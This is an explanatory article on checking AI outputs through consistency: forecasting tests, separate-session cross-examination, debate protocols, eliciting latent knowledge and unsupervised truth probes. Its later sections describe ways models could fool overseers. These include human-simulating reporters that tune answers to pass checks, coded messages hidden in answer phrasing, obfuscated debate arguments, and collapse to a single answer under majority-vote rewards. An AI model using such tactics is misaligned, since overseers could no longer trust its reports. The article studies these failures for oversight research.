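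They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 questions, along with about six related questions for each. The probabilities it gave for a question and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). They then used questions with known outcomes to train a small model that reads each group of forecasts, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revises the forecasts. The table compares this method with several alternatives. Inconsistency here means the failure of probabilities to add up to 100% when they should.

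| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −86% | −9.3% |
| Trained model, no training for consistency | −52% | −9.7% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −82% | −2.7% |
| Trained model, ten attempts at the same question instead of related ones | −58% | −8.9% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | −100% | +4.0% |

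The two methods that removed all the inconsistency either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Leaving out the consistency training made no clear difference to accuracy, but hiding the reasoning removed most of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from weighing more evidence and learning from known outcomes, with consistency largely a by-product.

### Separate sessions

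An overseer can also get consistent answers by asking all the questions at once. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave three models 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When each question had its own chat, the models broke most consistency rules more than half the time. When all the questions in a set shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 on only one. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency also almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions together.

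As with the linearity test, passing in a shared session is weak evidence, because the model can guess one answer and calculate the rest from it. In separate sessions, the answers will agree only if something else makes them consistent, such as stable knowledge of the subject or a fixed habit like always answering 50%.

The same problem arises when several AI agents share a task. In one of Kotawala's tests, four agents each took a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from it. Their answers added up to 250% because no agent had the information that the four sectors covered every possibility.

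Separate sessions also let the overseer add irrelevant details. Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, or that their "gut says the probability is around 70%". Most of these details made its forecasts less consistent, and the remark about 70% was among the most damaging. A forecast that changes because of a stranger's hunch deserves less trust, even if the overseer doesn't know the correct probability.

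### What a proven error is worth

Better systems may give inconsistent answers less often, but any inconsistency still proves that at least one answer is wrong, because the proof depends only on how the questions are related. For example, an amateur who would lose every game to the chess engine Leela still knows that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning.

The overseer can work out the minimum size of the largest error, but usually can't tell which answer is wrong. If Leela scores a position at 0.9 and the same position rotated at −0.1, at least one score is off by 0.5 or more. Andrews and Sarkar prove a general version for forecasts, in which the guaranteed profit per ticket equals the smallest possible value of the largest error. In the election example, the guaranteed profit of 10 cents per ticket means that at least one of the two forecasts is too high by ten points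 or more.

Violations also give a minimum error rate. If the answers are grouped into pairs that share no answers, and 10% of the pairs conflict, then at least 5% of all the answers are wrong, because each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong answer. An overseer could then rule out an assumed error rate of 1% without knowing which answers are wrong.

Whether a conflict matters depends on the decision. Suppose the supplier will insure a shipment if the chance of a port strike is above 10%. If a model gives 20% for one wording of the question and 35% for another, at least one answer is wrong, but the supplier would buy insurance either way. If it gives 4% and 15%, the answers fall on either side of the threshold, and the supplier should look for better evidence before deciding.

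Asking additional related questions can suggest which answer is wrong. If Leela gives one position a score of 0.8 but scores three rotated versions at about 0.1, the 0.8 looks suspicious. But the three lower scores could share a mistake (see "Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth"). The overseer can also look at the reasoning behind each answer. If the forecast of 4% is based on a union agreement that expired last month, the supplier has a good reason to distrust it.

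## Questioning a model about its derivation

The supplier could spot the expired union agreement because the model had mentioned it, but models often leave out such details until someone asks. In a cross-examination, the overseer or a second model elicits these details by asking about the steps of a derivation, the meaning of its terms and what follows from it.

Suppose a model tells the supplier that 40 crates will fit on one lorry, because each crate weighs 180 kilograms and the lorry can carry 8,000. The supplier might ask whether the 180 kilograms include the pallet, or how much weight is left for another order. The derivation leaves 800 kilograms, so if the model answers 500, it contradicts the derivation. The supplier can notice this without knowing what a crate actually weighs.

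### Suspects in separate rooms

Police question suspects in separate rooms so that neither can adjust their story to fit the other's. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) formalizes this idea. In its model, a verifier with limited computing power questions two provers, who may be dishonest and have immense computing power. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions start, and they can't predict the questions because the verifier chooses them at random.

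A small example shows what separation adds. Four deliveries will be at a warehouse at the same time, but it has only three loading bays. A model claims to have a schedule that gives each delivery its own bay, which is impossible. If the overseer asks in one session which bays deliveries A and B will use, the model can name two different bays, and it can do the same for any other pair in a new session.

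Suppose the overseer opens two sessions and tosses a coin. On heads, they ask both sessions about the same delivery and expect the same bay. On tails, they pick two deliveries at random, ask each session about a different one, and expect different bays.

Whatever strategy the sessions use, the false claim fails each round with a probability of at least 1/12. If the sessions would name different bays for some delivery, the check catches this on heads with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. If they would agree on every delivery, two of the four deliveries must share a bay, and the check picks that pair on tails with a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The chance that the false claim passes 53 rounds in a row is below 1%.

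The overseer should run these rounds one after another, because the rounds are not independent if it asks all the questions at once. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser assumed in an earlier version of *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that asking them all at once would work equally well, but later found that this was wrong.

A verifier can check far more when the provers are separated. Fortnow and colleagues report a later theorem that two separated provers can convince a verifier of any true claim that has a proof of up to exponential length, even when the proof is far too long for the verifier to read. Most computer scientists believe a single prover cannot do this.

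### When both witnesses are the same model

The loading-bay test works as well on two copies of one model as on two different models. The copies have the same knowledge, but this doesn't matter because the theory already lets the provers agree on everything in advance. Fortnow and colleagues prove that separated provers are equivalent to a table of answers fixed before the questions began. Fresh sessions keep the answers fixed in this way, as in the linearity test.

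That test works because no table of answers can pass every question, but a table of false answers can pass all the questions about the crates. If the crates weigh 210 kilograms each but the model's figure is 180, both copies will report 180 kilograms per crate, 7,200 in total and 800 to spare. Questioning the copies separately stops them from adjusting their answers to match, but it can't correct an error they share (see "Shared errors, and how to measure what a check is worth").

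Questioning a copy of the model can also help when a derivation is ambiguous. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles between two people who stood in for AI systems, with a third person as judge. A dishonest debater might argue that an ice cube displaces "the same amount" of water after melting, and decide later whether that meant weight or volume. Under the rules, the opponent can question a copy of the debater taken at the moment the debater made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. The debater therefore has to settle the meaning in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one substitute was to have teams of two.

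### Cross-examining factual claims

In *LM vs LM*, an early experiment with language models, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had an examiner model question another model about a factual claim for up to five rounds and then accept or reject the claim. For example, to check the claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in the Narnia books, the examiner asked for their birth order and ages. The questioned model could see its earlier replies, so its later answers were not separated from them.

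The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions. In each case the same model filled both roles, and the full method took the majority verdict of three examinations. The acceptance rates for correct claims are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model and check | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Are you sure?" | 88% | 64% | 1.4 |
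| ChatGPT, cross-examination | 85% | 16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-3, "Are you sure?" | 90% | 77% | 1.2 |
| GPT-3, cross-examination | 80% | 29% | 2.8 |

ChatGPT's claims were right 45.6% of the time before cross-examination, and about 82% of those that passed it were right. These models are long out of date, so the comparison between the methods is more useful than the rates.

Cohen and colleagues also asked the models to invent false answers, and the examiner caught these more easily than genuine mistakes. On a trivia test, ChatGPT rejected 98.6% of its invented answers but only 80.8% of its genuine mistakes. The gap was smaller on PopQA, where it rejected 93.9% and 84.0%. Presumably the model could often have given the correct answer, so its replies to the examiner's questions contradicted the invented one. An overseer who estimated the false pass rate from invented answers would therefore underestimate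 it for genuine mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that the witness had also given wrong supporting answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners). When questioned, it repeated this and added that three edges meet at each. Both answers were consistent with each other because they are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each.

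A better question would be how many faces an octahedron has, since the model has probably learned that fact separately. For any solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. Eight vertices with three edges at each make 12 edges, so the solid must have six faces. If the model answers that an octahedron has eight faces, its answers conflict. If it has confused the octahedron with a cube throughout, it will answer six and pass the check.

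Using different models to check an answer can reduce this problem only slightly. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) compared each sentence of an answer with other models' answers to reworded versions of the question, but didn't use follow-up questions. On 847 answers, the method flagged 53.2% of those with factual errors, and 83.8% of its flags were correct. When all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 51.8% and 77.2%. Using several models therefore made the flags more reliable but caught few additional errors.

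### Interrogating an invented person

Longer questioning doesn't necessarily expose a fabricated story. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interrogated AI systems playing a person, such as a patient or survey respondent. Each interrogation began with ten questions about age, work and family. Another 40 followed up on earlier replies, and a model searched the web for the places and institutions mentioned. The interrogator then repeated the first ten questions. The study covered 63 real people and ten AI personas from each of eight groups.

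Some contradictions appeared only when three replies were combined. One persona named its spouse, later reported that the person with that name had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of their marriage. No two of these replies conflict, so comparing them in pairs would have missed the contradiction.

Yet five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the real people did. The table shows three of them.

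| Group | Replies without a contradiction | Questions properly answered |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% |
| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% |

The personas did better partly because they evaded more questions or gave irrelevant replies, which leave little to contradict. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the two measures into one score, on which real people averaged 0.90 and the best group 0.81. An overseer who questions a model about its derivation should also count non-answers, because a model that answers every question with "this follows from standard results" will never contradict itself.

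The real people weren't inventing their lives, but a model judged that about 6% of their replies contradicted something they had told it earlier. A single contradiction in a long interrogation is therefore weak evidence of fabrication.

Most groups gave stable answers when the interrogator repeated the first ten questions in the same conversation, where they could see their earlier replies. In a fresh session, between 31% and 92% of answers matched, depending on the group. As in the loading bays example, asking again in a separate session can reveal that there was no fixed story.

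### A flaw that neither side can find

Even a determined examiner may not know where to look for a flaw. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. The debaters could do this for every physics question in the study.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. They pick an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argue:

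1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, the false step is the second, and otherwise it is the first. But nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which step to attack. The debater can split each step in the same way with new statements, which gives four steps, then eight. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and exactly one of them is false.

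Random questioning works badly here. If one step in 100 is bad, the chance that ten independent random questions hit it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Even if the overseer always recognises the bad step when they ask about it, ten questions that turn up no error raise a 60% confidence in the derivation only to about 62%. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad step, the overseer would need about 300 random questions, or 95 if they never asked about the same step twice. Either way, they would check nearly the whole derivation. If the argument could fail only when at least 20 of its 100 steps were bad, ten questions would catch a failed argument at least 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random questioning supports trust only in arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

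In the theorems about separated provers, the provers avoid this problem by answering from a proof encoded so that any mistake affects many answers. A derivation in ordinary English has no such encoding. Writing out every step for a person to check may not be possible either, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the version a human can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system can judge is short.

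An honest debater can object that a derivation must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound one. The judge then sees two debaters disagree about whether a long derivation contains an error, and neither can point to one. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right.

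### Betting on where the mistake is

Prover–estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is a way to train models so that obfuscation doesn't pay. It changes what the questioner has to do:

1. A prover answers the main question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, without having to find a flaw.
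3. The prover picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim down further, and the process repeats until a person can judge a small claim directly.

If the prover bets that a probability is too low, its reward is the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the probability. If it bets that the probability is too high, the sign is reversed. Human judgement determines the outcome only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the outcome comes from the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims, so the bet tests whether the estimator's successive estimates are consistent.

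If one of the 100 steps is wrong but its location is unknown, the estimator can give the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. (In practice the prover would have to split the steps over several rounds.) These probabilities are consistent because exactly one step is false and it could be any of them. If the prover picks a step at random and bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. The prover could make a large profit only by finding the flaw and exposing it.

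But suppose that all 100 steps are true. The estimator can give the same probabilities, and an honest prover gains only 0.01 by showing that a step is right. The method therefore has trouble rewarding a sound derivation that depends on every step.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In the derivation with 100 essential steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. To reject this conclusion, an estimator would have to set its probabilities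 for the supporting studies about 25 points too low on average, so an honest prover has much more to gain than in the derivation.

The honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With d = 2, this minimum is 1/64 for the drug studies and 1/1,000,000 for the 100-step derivation. When an argument is unstable, the method still protects against false conclusions but may reject true ones. For mathematical proofs, where every step usually matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof in Lean and using debate for less exact evidence.

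The theorem also requires that an honest prover know the right answer to every smaller claim and that the human judgements at the end be correct. The number of claims per round must be small, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims. This factor is 32,768 for five claims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

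Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers average rewards in training, not the soundness of a particular derivation. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so nobody could follow that procedure for a problem too hard to solve directly. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models for future work.

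### What a contradiction may show

If questioning produces a contradiction, the overseer still has to work out the cause. Suppose the model with the lorry derivation, which first gave 180 kilograms per crate, gives 210 when the supplier questions it. The answer may be false, because 40 crates at 210 kilograms would weigh 8,400 kilograms, over the limit.

The answer may also be true and the derivation invented. The model may have recalled that similar orders fit on one lorry and made up a weight to justify its answer. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, the witness had given wrong supporting answers in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim. In such cases, the contradiction is evidence against the derivation but doesn't show that the answer is false. An invented derivation isn't necessarily dishonest either. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often rely on intuition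 and have to construct a different argument for a layperson.

The supplier can investigate these two possibilities by weighing a crate. If the crate weighs 190 kilograms, the load comes to 7,600 kilograms, so the answer is right although both of the model's figures were wrong. If the supplier can't weigh one, it can ask for a new derivation in a fresh session, or for a backward check as described in "Recovering the question from the answer".

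The remaining possibility is that the model changed its figure to agree with the supplier, who may have asked, "Aren't those crates heavier than that?"

The "Are you sure?" test gives a rough idea of how readily some older models abandoned their answers. On the trivia questions, the reported figures imply that ChatGPT answered "no" for about 18% of its wrong claims and 1% of its right ones. LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model, did so for about 36% and 25%. A "no" was therefore strong evidence of an error from ChatGPT but weak evidence from LLaMA-7B. Some of these replies may have reflected genuine doubt, and the question applied hardly any pressure.

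Newer models also go along with false statements, at least when asked for help. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor asked for reading material about a false statement. The models generally objected less often to the requests for reading material, doing so in 65.3% of their replies. They were also less likely to object if the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. Going along with a false statement is different from abandoning a correct answer under challenge, but the results suggest that an overseer shouldn't build a guess into a question. For example, "What does each crate weigh?" is safer than "Since each crate weighs 210 kilograms, will they still fit?"

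The overseer can also miss a model's objection. In 29.4% of replies to requests for reading material, the models mixed pushback with affirmation, often putting the affirmation first. In a study with 300 people, readers sometimes mistook pushback for neutrality or even agreement.

The overseer can test whether a model is changing its answers just because it is challenged by using the same words to challenge it on a few anchors it has answered correctly. If it changes those answers as often as it changed the crate weight, then its changing the crate weight is no evidence that the original figure was wrong.

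## What models learn when consistency is the training goal

The likelihood ratios in earlier sections mostly come from systems that nobody had trained to pass the check. If developers train a system on its pass rate, or an overseer keeps trying answers until one passes, those ratios no longer apply, and a pass may be very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Retrying is the simplest case. In the earlier example of 1,000 contracts, 60% of the translations were right, wrong ones passed 30% of the time, and a pass raised the supplier's confidence to 82%. Suppose the model gets the same 40% of contracts wrong however often it tries. If the supplier requests up to ten translations of each contract and keeps the first that passes, about 97% of the contracts the model can't translate will eventually pass too. A pass then leaves the supplier only about 61% confident.

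Training a model on a consistency check goes further than just applying the check, because training changes the model. When an answer passes, training makes the behaviour that produced it more likely, whether the answer passed because it was right or for some other reason. If another way of passing is easier to learn than getting the answer right, the model may well learn that instead.

### Answering as a human would

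*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must somehow represent this trick to predict that the camera will show the picture, so an honest reporter could reveal it.

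People train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would get all of these right. The direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's state. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases correctly. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

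The human simulator would also do well on ordinary consistency checks. Someone who believes the diamond is safe also believes that nobody has stolen it and that the camera works, so the simulator's answers would fit the video and one another.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered looking for odd patterns across many inputs. Suppose a thief takes the diamond unless the vault's defences work, which happens 1% of the time. Some of the system's plans repeatedly access a certain memory location. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time, but people assume that the chance of tampering is still 1%. With these plans, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person would consider working defences and tampering equally likely explanations for such a video, and either would fully explain it. The human simulator would therefore report each for about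 a quarter of the plans but almost never report both, whereas two independent events of that frequency would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator would report tampering for 49% of the plans and, independently, working defences for 1%. Training could penalise a reporter if its reports of the two events coincide much less often than chance would predict.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that learns to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for suspicious patterns they would create, and changes some answers to remove the patterns without contradicting any video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

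Whether training would find the cheating strategy depends partly on how much computation it takes. The cheating reporter needs information about where people's expectations go wrong, while the direct translator has to interpret the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor a trillion times the size of a person's model of the world. A model only twice the size of the person's might reveal enough of the person's errors to guide the cheating, and cheating would then take far less computation than honesty. They call this argument very far from watertight, and think that some consistency check may still make honesty the strategy that takes less computation.

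"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also proposes using consistency to compress the reporter. The overseer could specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and have the system search the predictor's state for something that behaves that way, instead of spelling out how to recognise a diamond there. This might take less information than a full model of human beliefs, so a preference for simple reporters could favour the direct translator. However, "whatever a person would think is a diamond" is also rare, hard and sparkly, so the search would have to exclude the human simulator. Nobody knows whether there is a simple way to do that.

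### More ways to cheat

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the diamond example, awarded $274,000 for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* group the proposals by the counterexamples on which they fail.

One proposal would compress the predictor's state into a summary detailed enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. A reporter that saw only the summary would struggle to work out what a person watching the video would believe. But the system that writes the summary could run the human simulator and store only the resulting answers. That summary would be very short, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people, and it would contain all their mistakes. It isn't clear that any system could compute such a summary efficiently, so the proposal still seems to make cheating harder.

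Other proposals would reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state. If a real diamond and a hacked camera produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would consider compatible with the video. It might report a safe diamond in one case and a hacked camera in another. Each set of answers is coherent, but the differences between sets are unrelated to what happened.

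To rule this out, some entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's state. Random stories should be little help, but the reporter could send the second system coded messages through the phrasing of its answers, or through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Stripping out the phrasing and leaving out irrelevant questions would stop the crudest codes. But whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts uncertain, including whether tampering occurred, and the reporter could encode messages in its answers about those.

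*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a model's behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's example, a model answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers can't check its answers about sunshine directly. A model that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts which answers the developers would judge correct can both earn full marks. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce the second model, and it doesn't apply to methods that use the model's internal state.

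### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search does use the internal state. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) as a way to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, without any labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. Write each statement as a question and add each possible answer, such as "Is Turku in Finland? Yes" and "Is Turku in Finland? No".
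2. Run both versions through the model and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the largest difference between the two groups would be the added word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the version is true.

If p⁺ is the probe's output for "Yes" and p⁻ is its output for "No", the loss is

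L = average of { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² }.

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as the negation rule does for forecasts. The second penalizes a forecaster who always answers 50%, giving a total loss of 0 + 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

A probe that reverses every answer has the same loss, so the method can't tell which end of the scale means "true". An anchor could settle that. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues pointed out a more serious problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

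p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The loss can't distinguish this probe from one that detects truth, just as the linearity test can't distinguish one linear function from another.

A linear probe can detect only properties that the model's activations represent in a simple enough form. The method therefore tends to find whichever suitable property is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt and found that the probe could track whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was true.

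### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stricter kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, assigns true or false labels to a set of examples. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't break simple logical rules. The score for a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

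Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the other examples, I(D) is the number of logical conflicts, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the logical rules, labelling every example "true" would make the labels easy to predict. For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true.

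There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time, resolving any conflicts this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. On two benchmarks, one of common misconceptions and one of solutions to school maths problems, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. On a third, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, its score matched that of an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on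 maths and code.

In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people scored 60%. The people's labels for the training examples never broke the logical rule, but only 53.8% were right, so checking them against the rule would not have exposed the errors.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method couldn't do. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and created pairs of poems in which only the correct answer contained the word "sun". The instructions just asked which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The labels could still have been highly predictable from one another, since the model could apply its own idea of a good poem throughout, so an overseer who relied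 on the score would have had no warning that the labels were wrong.

### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Standard benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work because truth is often the most obvious difference between their examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) created harder datasets. They tested contrast-consistent search, several related probes, and a less compute-intensive substitute for internal coherence maximization that repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also trained a probe on easy questions with known answers, which compared the sizes of numbers, and applied it to harder questions.

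The researchers first tested distracting features. Each maths problem had one right and one wrong solution, and they altered one at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Presumably a person's opinion is a more prominent feature to a language model than punctuation.

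On political statements, nearly every method tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing, even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

Another test used unbalanced training data. If every training statement is true, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average from that group then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". As expected, contrast-consistent search did much worse when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct. But it did about as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong, although the same argument applies.

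In a more practical test, the methods had to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They were scored by how often they ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. An overseer looking for rare sabotage would have almost only harmless examples to train on. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

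Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what the government ought to do. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions scores near the middle. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

Combining several probes or adding some easy labelled questions helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people would use such methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

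### Training on the majority vote

Agreement between several answers to the same question can also serve as a training reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter maths model answer each question 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, so the training needed no answer key.

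Rewarding a model for consistency worked well at first. The model's accuracy on new contest problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third and largest set, it reached 75% of that model's final performance after 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward suddenly rose. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

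If all 32 of a model's answers to a problem match, each earns the maximum reward of 1, so the model can get full reward by answering "12" to everything, which is much easier than solving every problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Without these anchor problems, the rising reward would look like progress. DuPO's reward, which depends on recovering a hidden part of the question, should discourage this particular shortcut, because giving the same answer to every question doesn't help recover a number that is hard to guess.

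The reward can mislead well before a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model on the same 2024 AIME problems. With the voting reward, the share of answers that agreed with the majority rose much faster than it did with a reward based on the correct answers. Once that share reached its limit, accuracy levelled off at 22%, up from 7.5% before training. Training with the correct answers gave 63%, but this is an upper bound because that model was learning the answers to its own test.

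### Why wrong votes can still help

The early improvement is puzzling because a vote can only return an answer the model already favours. If most of the 32 answers to a question are wrong in the same way, training rewards the mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at a whole batch of questions instead of one.

Each training step adds up the changes from all the questions in the batch and applies the total to the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and the harm depends on whether the wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

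As a simplified example, suppose 200 right labels each push the model one unit towards better reasoning, and 56 wrong labels each push it one unit some other way. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √56, or 7.5 units, compared with 200 from the right labels. If they all push in the same direction, they total 56 units, and larger batches don't reduce their share of the push.

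Wilson and colleagues prove a general version. In a large batch, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from correct labels, approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's misdirected error and its correct contribution. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much the errors and the correct contributions, respectively, point in the same direction across questions. If the errors share no direction, ρ_e is 0 and the misdirected part disappears, however many labels are wrong.

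To test this, they compared different rewards on the same set of answers from a small model. The last column of the table gives the cosine between each reward's expected update and the expected update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
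|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Correct labels, some flipped by answer length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct labels, some flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, some flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Flipping labels by answer length, which marks the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, does far more damage than flipping the same share of labels at random. Labeling errors from majority voting behaved like random flips on all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured. In the first training batch of a larger model, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

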